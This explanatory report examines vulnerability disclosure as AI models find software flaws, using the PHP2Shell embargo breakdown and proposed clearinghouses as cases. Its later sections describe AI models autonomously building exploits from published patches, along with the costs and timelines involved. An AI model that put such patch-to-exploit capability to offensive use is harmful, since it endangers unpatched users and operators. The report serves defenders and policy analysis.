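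A developer working for the project noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing faults found in an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to third-party extensions. The maintainers could not agree on a fix and prioritised clearer problems. They have since called the delay an organisational failure, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*.

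In May 2026 The PHP Foundation (2026), the non-profit that pays many of the language's developers, won a security grant from Alpha-Omega, the fund that also backs Akrites. At the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to turn the old problem into a working attack in less than two weeks. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found both flaws independently and used Google's Gemini to help check the patches, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu*.

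The repair took another ten weeks because it required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Under the shorter deadlines that Anthropic will apply from January, even with the extension for progress, the details could have come out on 24 September, almost four weeks before the patch.

OpenAI says it led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies during those weeks, with Wiz and Cloudflare helping to prepare protections. Linux distributors and companies that support old versions of PHP received the patches in advance, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026).

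### How the embargo broke

The table's dates up to September come from @IT's summary of the project's account. The October times come from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which combines the PHP Foundation's account with Fastly's own records. Fastly is a company that carries and filters web traffic.

| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to run code on a server; OpenAI independently reports the same cause; the fix becomes the project's top priority |
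| 24 August | Wiz reports another way to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers spread online, with a wrong release time and severity score |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working, then deletes it, but copies spread |
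| 20 October, about 23:00 | Advice given to a few critical infrastructure providers may have leaked |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, the company behind Athena, publishes software images containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patches |

One of the first people to post the identifiers was a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other PHP users. The consultant later apologised and said that a contact, relying on somebody else's word, had wrongly said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

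According to DT Next's *What Is PHP?*, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, and it is unclear how the attacker learned of them. The flaws may have leaked earlier, or the attacker may have found them independently, as three research teams had done within about five weeks. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, but at least one attacker also knew of them by 17 October.

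Chainguard's part was different because it knew about the embargo. It had received the patch in confidence, as other distributors had, and published it more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while most users still had no patch to install, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had first talked to several other researchers, released the fix to everyone and not only to customers, and told the group immediately.

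Fastly's records support Lorenc only in showing that scanning had begun before Chainguard published anything. They do not resolve the foundation's objection, because a patched image reveals much more to an attacker than an identifier does. The decision also matters for Athena, whose members trust Chainguard with information about their unfixed flaws.

### Closed websites and the first break-ins

On 21 October CISA and the National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or take affected systems offline, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took sites down as a precaution, and parts of Wikipedia went offline. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance on the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

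Reports of attacks in the first days were hard to interpret. Cloudflare counted millions of related requests within 24 hours, but the web host Webglobe found that the thousands it received were mostly scans by tools that check whether a server is vulnerable. PHP's security team found no working exploit among the samples that circulated right after the release, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. The article is Webglobe's own account, but the company had little to gain by saying that most of the requests were not attacks.

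The first confirmed successful attacks came on 24 October, three days after the patch. Attackers ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers that security researcher Adel Karimi had set up in ways that favoured the attacker, according to Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026). The next day, somebody broke into a public test server in a Bitcoin prize contest, about 19 hours after the contest opened (Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*).

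A real attack is harder than these tests suggest. As of 23 October, the security firm CrowdStrike had seen no successful attacks, and said that an attacker must adapt an exploit to the target's exact PHP version, application and supporting software. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA nevertheless added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 26 October. Federal agencies had three days to patch them and check whether anyone had already broken in.

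The worst damage reported so far involved firewalls. Palo Alto Networks builds PHP into the software that manages its firewalls, and had no fixed version ready on 25 October, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux to take full control of some of these firewalls. In one network affiliated with the US government, they decrypted a stored password and then tried passwords on every user account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*.

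Three weeks after the patch, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts told ITPro that the threat had been overblown. The true number could be higher because one form of the attack reads passwords and keys out of the server's memory and returns them inside an ordinary cookie, leaving no planted program for investigators to find.

### How many servers have the patch

More than half of the 50 million-plus exposed servers were still unpatched in mid-November, according to data from the internet-scanning company Censys, cited in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives other estimates of the number exposed, from about two million hosts to more than five million. The counts probably measure different things, since one machine can host many sites.

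The unpatched share is also uncertain, because external scans can miss vulnerable servers and count repaired ones as vulnerable. Many servers hide their PHP version, and a distributor can add the fix to an old version without changing its number. OVHcloud, whose platform hosts more than six million websites, repaired all fifteen PHP versions it runs there, including eight with no official fix. A scan that relied on version numbers would count some of those repaired sites as vulnerable. If Censys allowed for such repairs, more than 25 million servers were still vulnerable a month after the patch.

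Old PHP versions were the main obstacle. Nearly 73% of installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Webglobe updated the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, but kept working on the oldest versions through the next day.

On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which bypasses the October fix, so even servers with the October patch needed another (Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*).

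### Who coordinated it

OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and foreign partners before the release, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Public accounts of the response describe no role for Gold Eagle, Akrites or Athena. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, OpenAI belongs to Akrites and Chainguard runs Athena, but their involvement in the response does not mean that the flaws passed through any of these platforms.

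CISA is recorded as having received early notice, issued the warning and set the agencies' deadline. OpenAI handled the coordination, and the maintainers led the fixes and the release. On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for future cases. Maintainers and researchers would first confirm and fix the flaw, and governments would join at the third stage.

### What a clearinghouse could have changed

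The reports reached the right people without a body to forward them. The PHP Foundation had asked for the audit, and Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all knew where to send their findings. The 2024 warning also reached the right people, since it came from the project's own developer, but they did not act on it in time. A body that forwards reports would not have changed that.

A clearinghouse could have helped most with checking and merging reports. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. They grouped the reports that shared a cause while also dealing with more than 100 others that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI tools helped, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch. Gold Eagle or Akrites could have taken over much of the sorting, giving the maintainers more time for the repair. That might not have shortened the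 ten weeks much, because redesigning how PHP handles errors requires people who know the engine.

A ranking would have mattered in 2024, when PHP2Shell looked minor because nobody had an exploit, but by October 2026 everyone could see it was urgent. A clearinghouse could now run frontier models on bugs that projects have set aside and tell the maintainers which ones have become dangerous. CISA's staff have already done this with a lesser flaw in another product. In October a central body might also have told operators which set-ups attackers could break into first, so that some sites could have stayed up. That advice would have been risky, though, because attackers succeeded on the decoys the day after CrowdStrike reported no successes.

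Two hosts separately repaired the oldest versions of PHP. OVHcloud wrote a fix for PHP 5.3 to 7.3, and Webglobe wrote one for versions older than 5.6. Webglobe took its fixes for some newer versions from volunteer packager Ondřej Surý, whose download servers were overloaded. A clearinghouse could have collected one tested fix for each old version and offered it from servers that could handle the demand. It could also have kept a list of products that include PHP and made sure their makers were ready. Palo Alto, whose firewalls later proved the most serious weak point, works with both Athena and Lightwell, but it is not clear how much notice it had.

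Sending the news to everyone through a single system that marked it as secret could have prevented one of the leaks, because the consultant's contacts would have had less reason to think there was no embargo. It would not have stopped Calif, which had made its own video, or Chainguard, which knew the agreed date. The advice that may have leaked late on 20 October had gone to critical infrastructure providers, the same kind of organisation that Gold Eagle is meant to warn. Warning more of them sooner would have created more chances for a leak.

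A clearinghouse could not have installed the patches. Webglobe had to restart services, which briefly took sites down, and owners of products that include PHP had to wait for the vendor. The maintainers responded to the emergency by asking the companies, hosts and governments that rely on PHP for steady funding, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

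### An unusual project

PHP is a poor guide to how most flaws will be handled. It had a grant for security work, an audit already under way and OpenAI to organise the response. The two volunteers in the earlier example have none of these, so a clearinghouse would probably help them more than it would have helped PHP. But secrets were unusually hard to keep in PHP's case because so many people had a stake in it, and a flaw in a small library might stay under embargo without trouble.

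One emergency also cannot show how often embargoes fail, because those that hold attract no attention. Much of the evidence comes from organisations with something to defend or sell, including OpenAI, Chainguard and the firms that filter web traffic. Nobody has explained publicly how the attacker on 17 October knew what to try, which is the most important question for judging the embargo. If the information leaked from the coalition, fewer people should have had it, but if the attacker found the flaw independently, ten weeks of secrecy was too long.

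## What information the platforms need and who sees it before a fix

How long a flaw can safely stay secret depends on how many people know the details and how soon somebody else will find it. Clearinghouses need detailed reports to merge duplicates, rank flaws and warn the right vendors, but most of those details would also help an attacker.

### What a useful record contains

No single organisation could write a complete record of the flaw in the invented image library, because the information is scattered.

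| Information | Who has it | Why they may not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | The finder knows which version it tested; the maintainers can trace the rest | Tracing old versions takes time that volunteers may not have |
| Proof that attackers could use the flaw | The finder | A leaked exploit is ready to use |
| Model and method | The finder | Prompts and tools are trade secrets and show others how to repeat the search |
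| Progress on a fix | The maintainers, and each vendor for its own product | A vendor without a fix would be admitting that its customers are exposed |
| Who already knows | Everyone who has passed the report on | Confidentiality agreements may forbid it |
| Products that contain the library | The vendors | The list shows competitors and attackers what is inside a product |
| Machines that run those products | The operators | The list is a guide to targets |

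Platforms need proof that reported flaws are real. Daniel Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan of curl, which listed five "confirmed" flaws in 178,000 lines of code, according to CyberScoop. People who checked them found that four were false alarms or harmless and the fifth was minor. Joshua Copeland of the software company Crescendo wants Gold Eagle to set minimum standards of evidence, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*.

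Those standards don't have to require a working exploit. An image that crashes the library is enough for the two volunteers to reproduce the flaw and test a fix, so the finder can withhold the code that takes over the hospital's viewer. But a crash doesn't show how much control an attacker could gain, so the ranking would be less certain.

Knowing which model produced a report helps a platform judge how far to trust it. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and tooling on the code of one working product. Depending on the combination, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports were wrong or impossible to confirm. The models also tended to overstate severity, partly because they could not see all the other safeguards around the code.

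The last two rows of the table are most useful together. The viewer's vendor can see from its software bill of materials that the viewer contains the library, and the hospital knows which machines run the viewer. Once a fix is public, each can check its own list without showing it to anyone. During an embargo, a clearinghouse that asked every vendor whether it used the library would tell them all where to look for a flaw. To warn only the vendors that use it, the clearinghouse would need vendors' component lists beforehand. It wouldn't need the hospital's inventory if the vendor knew its customers and passed the warning on.

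Operators' inventories have gaps anyway. Federal News Network's *Gold Eagle won’t stop breaches on its own* (2026) argues that break-ins often start with a cloud application or AI tool that the IT department didn't know about. The public lists also fill fewer gaps than before because, according to Black Duck's *NVD Changes 2026* (2026), NIST's new priority criteria cover little beyond flaws that attackers have used, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in officially "critical" software. A small image library might fall outside all three groups, and the hospital's scanner would then depend on whatever product list the finder or the platform had supplied.

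### One flaw and three finders

The platforms' existing rules already imply a rough version of the flowchart that Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expects. For the image flaw, it would read:

1. Write to the two volunteers, as most finders will.
2. If they don't answer for about two weeks, or the flaw affects several vendors, ask CERT/CC for help. To involve CISA, use its platform, VINCE-NT.
3. A member of Athena can go to Chainguard first, which passes the flaw and a fix to Akrites.
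4. If nobody maintains the library, ask Akrites to fix it.
5. A company with findings in bulk can send them to Gold Eagle, if it is a participant.
6. Shortly before the release, tell the Linux distributors through their private list.
7. A firm that does business in China must tell the industry ministry within 48 hours, whatever anyone else has agreed.

The order in which people see reports is unsettled. Athena's members bring in the volunteers last, while everyone else starts with them. Accounts of Gold Eagle also differ. In CISA's account, given in Jamison, Gold Eagle screens reports before they go to VINCE, but the law firm Steptoe says people report through VINCE and the reports then go to Gold Eagle for sorting.

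Suppose three finders discover the image flaw within a week.

| Day | Event | New readers of the details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank sends the flaw to Athena and asks for a 30-day embargo | Chainguard |
| 4 | An AI company writes to the volunteers and gives them 90 days | The volunteers |
| 6 | An independent researcher writes to the volunteers, who are busy and don't answer | None |
| 20 | The researcher opens a case on VINCE-NT | CISA's analysts, then any vendors they invite |
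| 25 | Chainguard passes its fix to Akrites, which contacts the volunteers | The Akrites case team |

By day 25 Chainguard, the AI company, CISA, Akrites and the volunteers each have a record of the same flaw. Only the volunteers have heard about all three discoveries, so they have to notice that the reports match, even though they have the least time. CISA could have matched the AI company's report with the researcher's if the company had also reported to Gold Eagle, and Akrites could have matched it with the bank's if the company had reported there. No published arrangement would bring all three reports together.

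The deadlines also conflict. The bank's embargo ends on day 31 and the AI company's on day 94. CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor, which here means about day 65. Once anyone publishes, the vulnerability is public, so the shortest embargo effectively applies to everyone, and the other participants may not know when it ends.

AI screening can also discard records of real flaws. In their experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own findings, much as a clearinghouse might use AI to screen what it receives. Across all the combinations, the models kept 3,979 confirmed findings and threw out 455 that later review showed to be real, or about one in ten of the real findings. Gold Eagle's AI front end could lose some in the same way.

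The move to VINCE-NT creates a smaller gap. CISA is leaving inactive cases on the old platform, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If somebody had reported the image flaw two years ago and the case had become inactive, an analyst would have to search both systems to find it.

### What shared identifiers can fix

The simplest remedy is to give the flaw a CVE identifier early. CERT/CC advises participants to include the identifier in every draft they share before publication, so that everyone uses the same name for the flaw. Both reporters and vendors can request one.

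For example, one person discovered a flaw in libheif, a library that reads a common format for phone photos. The security firm Hacktron reported that the flaw exposed Discourse, a forum program that uses libheif. The two projects' advisories credit different finders, but Hacktron's *Advisories* lists the case under a single CVE number, so a reader can tell that updating the library is part of the fix.

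Under embargo, though, the bank, the AI company and the researcher could each obtain a CVE number for the image flaw, and the hospital's scanner might later list it as three separate problems. A CVE number can also reveal that an undisclosed flaw exists. The first public sign of PHP2Shell was its CVE numbers.

Common formats reduce retyping and misreading. In July, cybersecurity agencies from several countries advised software makers to record the type of mistake and a standard severity score with each identifier. They also recommended publishing advisories in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format that software can read, according to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*. SC Media reports that VINCE-NT describes the status of a flaw in terms closer to those in CSAF and CVE records. A vendor's statement that its product is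 affected could then pass from a case to the public record without anyone rewriting it.

These formats mainly help at publication. When one platform hands a case to another, the two must also agree on who has seen it and when the embargo ends. Allen Householder of CERT/CC designed a protocol called Vultron for disclosures that involve many parties. The CERT/CC documentation lists it as background reading. The platforms could build on Vultron instead of writing four separate procedures.

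No report format is enough to determine whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) counts two reports as a match only if they agree on the path through the code, the underlying mistake, what the attacker must control and the resulting harm. This strict test would suit a clearinghouse.

### How soon will somebody else find it?

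When Akrites launched, Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, questioned its emphasis on confidentiality. He argued that flaws found by language models are not secret, and that treating them as secret might slow fixes and make things worse. One commenter wanted finders to publish flaws immediately with a trial patch. Another objected that once the easy flaws are gone, a model needs guidance from someone who knows the project. A third thought maintainers should have enough private time to look for similar mistakes.

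A simple model helps to test Corbet's claim. Suppose that each day there is the same small chance, h, that somebody else finds the flaw. The chance that nobody finds it during an embargo of T days is then exp(−hT), and the chance of at least one rediscovery is 1 − exp(−hT). The result depends heavily on h:

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
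| 20% a year | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% a week | 36% | 49% | 74% |

Two studies from 2017, when people did most of the searching for flaws, are the usual sources for yearly rates of rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had built or acquired over 14 years. It found that in a typical year, others discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that the study could count only public disclosures. It would miss a flaw that a foreign intelligence service found and kept secret, which is the case that matters most during an embargo.

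The 20% figure needs more correction. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted flaws that at least two people had independently reported to the same project. Its first version, in July, gave a peak rate of 19.6%, for 2016. The October revision removed duplicates created by Google's own testing tools and repeat reports from the same person. The revised rate was 12.7% across all the software studied and 21.9% for Android alone.

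More importantly, the rate was not constant. Within a month of the first report, 6.9% of the flaws in Chrome and 13.9% of those in Android had been reported by a second person. At 20% a year, the model gives only 1.8% for a month, so it understates the early risk by a factor of roughly four to eight. The rate probably varies because some flaws are easy to find and several people find them almost at once, while others may stay hidden for years.

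This weakens the case for a 30-day deadline. In the table, at 20% a year, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 removes about two thirds of the risk. In the Chrome data, the rate rose only from 6.9% after one month to 10.2% after a year, so the same cut would have removed at most a third. A 30-day deadline does not reduce the risk in the first days, when it is highest.

### What AI finders have in common

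No study has measured a daily rediscovery rate for AI finders, but several measure how far their discoveries overlap. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24 combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws, of which only 38, or 14.3%, were found by only one model. An average run found about 70 of the 265, or roughly a quarter. If each independent search has a one-in-four chance of finding a given flaw, the risk of rediscovery during an embargo is 25% with one search, 44% with two and 76% with five. The assumed rate of 10% a week therefore corresponds to between one and two searches a month, which seems low for a popular library.

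The real overlap between strangers is probably smaller, because every combination in this study examined the same preselected files with the same scanning software. The code was also for a web service, and older kinds of code are harder to search. HoF-Bench tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI. Together the models found 85 of them, and the best single model found 65. The researchers had told each model which files to examine. The image flaw is a classic mistake in C, the language of much basic infrastructure, and on the benchmark's 45 C flaws the typical model found only 14 in four attempts.

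Flaws linked to Mythos were even harder to find. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the models were again given the right file, but GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to give a reliable success rate. None of the three studies used the strongest security models, which would presumably find more.

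Maintainers' experience is consistent with the higher estimates. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while an embargo was still running. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs reported to the file-sharing project Samba had been reported more than once, close to the 30% duplicate rate at Akrites.

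The 2017 rates are therefore a poor guide to flaws found by AI, and Corbet is probably right that many such flaws do not stay secret for long. But that doesn't justify dropping embargoes altogether, because most people who rediscover a flaw report it. If one finder in ten were an attacker, a 36% chance of rediscovery in 30 days would mean about a 4% chance that an attacker had found the flaw. Publishing without a fix would reveal the flaw to every attacker at once, including those who would never have searched for it. Bagnall adds that language models help attackers work backwards from a patch, which makes it more important that everyone patches at the same time.

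The better response is to vary the length of the embargo. A flaw that a cheap model found in one pass should be embargoed for only days, and one that took an expert weeks of guided searching could be embargoed for longer. A platform can make that distinction only if finders record their method. A second independent report is an even clearer reason to shorten the embargo, but in the example with three finders, only the volunteers would have seen it.

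Hints about a flaw also shorten the search for it. The project behind Wasmtime, a program that runs code in a sealed-off environment, used to announce security releases three days ahead without giving details. In May, Schneidereit (2026) started a discussion titled *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?*, in which the maintainer Alex Crichton said such a notice invited anyone watching to use a language model to find the flaw. Hacktron's public list of pending reports gives more detail. It includes a flaw in the print-file program Ghostscript, listed as critical and as allowing remote code execution.

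### One store as a target

Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf shares Katie Moussouris's fear of a "bug jackpot". He told TechTarget that state-sponsored hackers would find a vast central database inviting.

A longer embargo also increases the number of unfixed flaws a thief could take. If Gold Eagle received 200,000 cases, the low end of what CISA is preparing for, evenly over a year and kept each secret for 30 days, it would hold about 16,400 unfixed flaws at any time. With a 90-day embargo, it would hold about 49,300. Duplicates and false reports would reduce both figures, but tripling the embargo would still triple the number of flaws held.

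The agencies have described their protections only in general terms. The Record reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the launch that the coordination hub allowed "processing and secure sharing". CISA says VINCE-NT has more secure messaging and file sharing and protects sensitive data while participants work together. CISA could reasonably withhold technical details of the defences and still say how many people can open an unpublished report, whether it stores exploits separately and when it deletes them.

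A break-in at the Treasury, which houses Gold Eagle, has made those questions more pressing. On 24 November 2026 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that someone had gained "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems". Help Net Security's *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (2026) quotes the alert, in which FinCEN also said it had taken some systems offline as a precaution. FinCEN extended certain filing deadlines to 30 December, after companies that submit reports in batches had run into failures from 18 November. It has not confirmed that the intrusion caused those failures, according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury’s FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* (2026).

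FinCEN has not said who broke in or whether they took anything. CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* reports that the FBI, CISA and outside specialists are investigating. It cites a source who said there was no evidence of a breach of the databases that record who owns companies.

No public information connects the intrusion to Gold Eagle, and CISA, which is not part of the Treasury, hosts VINCE-NT, so the breach isn't evidence that the flaws are badly protected. But it matters to banks deciding whether to volunteer their findings, because they also have to send FinCEN their suspicious activity reports. Help Net Security also lists recent incidents at the FBI, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent.

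Moussouris advises anyone who runs such a store to plan for a breach. If a store of flaws were breached, its operator would have to tell every affected maintainer and vendor immediately, since the thieves would know everything in it. With 16,400 unfixed flaws, most recipients could not patch in time, so a good plan has to start with storing fewer flaws.

### Keeping less in one place

A clearinghouse could delete each exploit once its analysts had confirmed the flaw, or it could leave the exploit with the finder, who would demonstrate it on request. A thief would then get descriptions, which are still dangerous but take more work to use. The clearinghouse could also delete the remaining secret details once the fix was out.

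Platforms could also look for duplicates without pooling their reports. Each would reduce a report to a fingerprint made from the library's name, the faulty function and the type of mistake, and share only the fingerprint. A simple version would be easy to break, because a library with 2,000 functions and 100 types of mistake has only 200,000 possible fingerprints. A laptop could compute them all in about a second and see which one was on the list. A stronger cryptographic method, private set intersection, lets two parties learn only which entries they have in common, though a dishonest participant could still enter guesses to see which ones matched. Fingerprints would also miss some duplicates, because two correct reports may name different functions. In HoF-Bench, 31 of the 95 flaws involved more than one file.

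Another approach is to limit who can read each case. In VINCE, the vendors and the reporter in a case share one space, which CERT/CC says is faster and builds more trust than passing messages through a coordinator. This works well for five vendors, but the image library is in hundreds of products, and each vendor added to the case could leak it. A coordinator could invite vendors in stages, starting with those that need the most time to build and test an update, though those invited last could fairly complain.

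Lists of trusted readers also tend to grow. Wasmtime's maintainers considered replacing their public notice with a private list of organisations that make serious use of the program. They proposed regularly asking everyone on the list to justify their place again, and removing anyone who did not give a convincing reply. Larger platforms could easily copy that rule.

Storing the records in several places also carries risks. By day 25, details of the image flaw are already stored in five places, including the volunteers' email, which is probably easier to break into than VINCE-NT. A central store reduces the danger only if it replaces some of those copies, but under the current arrangements Gold Eagle would add a sixth.

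## Whether the platforms can help before the next wave of flaws

A clearinghouse could keep its records secure and still pass on fixes too late. The next wave of flaws will come partly from stronger models finding mistakes that today's models miss, and partly from attackers getting models like the ones that only vetted defenders can use now.

AI models are quickly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the longest hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have beaten its earlier projections.

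### What has to happen in time

The head start is the time between defenders and attackers getting AI models of comparable hacking skill. While it lasts, defenders can find flaws that most attackers cannot. A platform is useful against the next wave if:

time to validate + time to fix + time to install < head start

This is generous to the platforms, because it assumes that defenders find the flaw on the first day. If they find it two months later, they have two months less to fix it.

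Releasing the patch creates a second, much tighter time limit, because attackers can read the patch. People then have to install it within the time-to-exploit, the time between a patch's release and the first known attack, which is negative when attacks come first.

### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the best estimate of how soon attackers could have the abilities of today's best closed models. An attacker can remove their safeguards and use them where the developer cannot see. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated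 attack on a company network of about 20 machines, it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer such simulations.

AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic's researchers think one soon did. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu's next model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. By their account, Glasswing gave defenders a head start of about five months.

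Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and an outside estimate is slightly less alarming. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so that would make it equal to the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot announced the next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was stronger again. It solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without restrictions solved 90.5%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the public version's training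 because it did not want open weights to push the limits of cyber capability. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

One developer cannot lengthen defenders' head start alone. Moonshot's restraint probably gave them little extra time, because by the company's own count another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%.

By the time attackers can download a model as capable as today's best, defenders will already be working through flaws found by its successor. If AISI's doubling time holds, the best closed models will handle tasks 1.8 times as long as today's after four months, and 2.8 times as long after seven.

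### How soon attackers use a patch

The average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2025 figure, from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), means that exploitation began about a week before a patch on average, but it covers only flaws that somebody exploited. A few flaws that attackers used for months before a patch can also lower the average considerably.

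According to newer figures from the security firm Rapid7, in the third quarter of 2026 attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of exploitation started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Mandiant counts from the patch and Rapid7 from disclosure, so these figures do not mean that attackers have slowed down since Mandiant's report.

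Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Attackers exploited 11 of the 18 before a patch existed, up from 8 in 2025. They exploited the other 7 or so only after a patch was released, up from 2.5. Installing patches faster could stop these later attacks, which account for most of the growth. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches.

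Experiments show that AI is good at turning patches into exploits. Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview 21 recent patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight exploits that took full control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first demonstration of an attack took 31 minutes and the slowest full exploit took 5.7 hours.

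Few attackers can use Mythos, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. For each of six Firefox releases in September and October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, after Epoch AI had spent more than $100,000 in all on preparation and testing. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about the same in total but failed.

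Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think that may be too slow. The hospital's scan viewer would be a far easier target, because the fix to the image library is one public line and the vendor might take months to ship it.

Real attackers do not yet seem to work this way on a large scale. Pogorelec writes that AI featured in only 8% of the reports Rapid7 tracked. The credit-rating company Moody's attributes this to the cost of computing and limited access to the best models, and expects both barriers to be temporary. The cost is already low, at about $85 for a full run through AISI's simulated network with the older Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

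### How long defenders take

Moody's also measured the other side. Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days to patch the rest, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. The 107-day figure is the relevant one here, because a flaw that defenders find first has no known attacks. The other two steps have rougher figures:

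| Step | Days | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Validate | 14 | The older open-source response team's limit for a first assessment |
| Fix | 14 | Average for severe flaws that Anthropic reported in the spring |
| Install, in half of cases | 107 | Moody's median |
| Total | 135 | |

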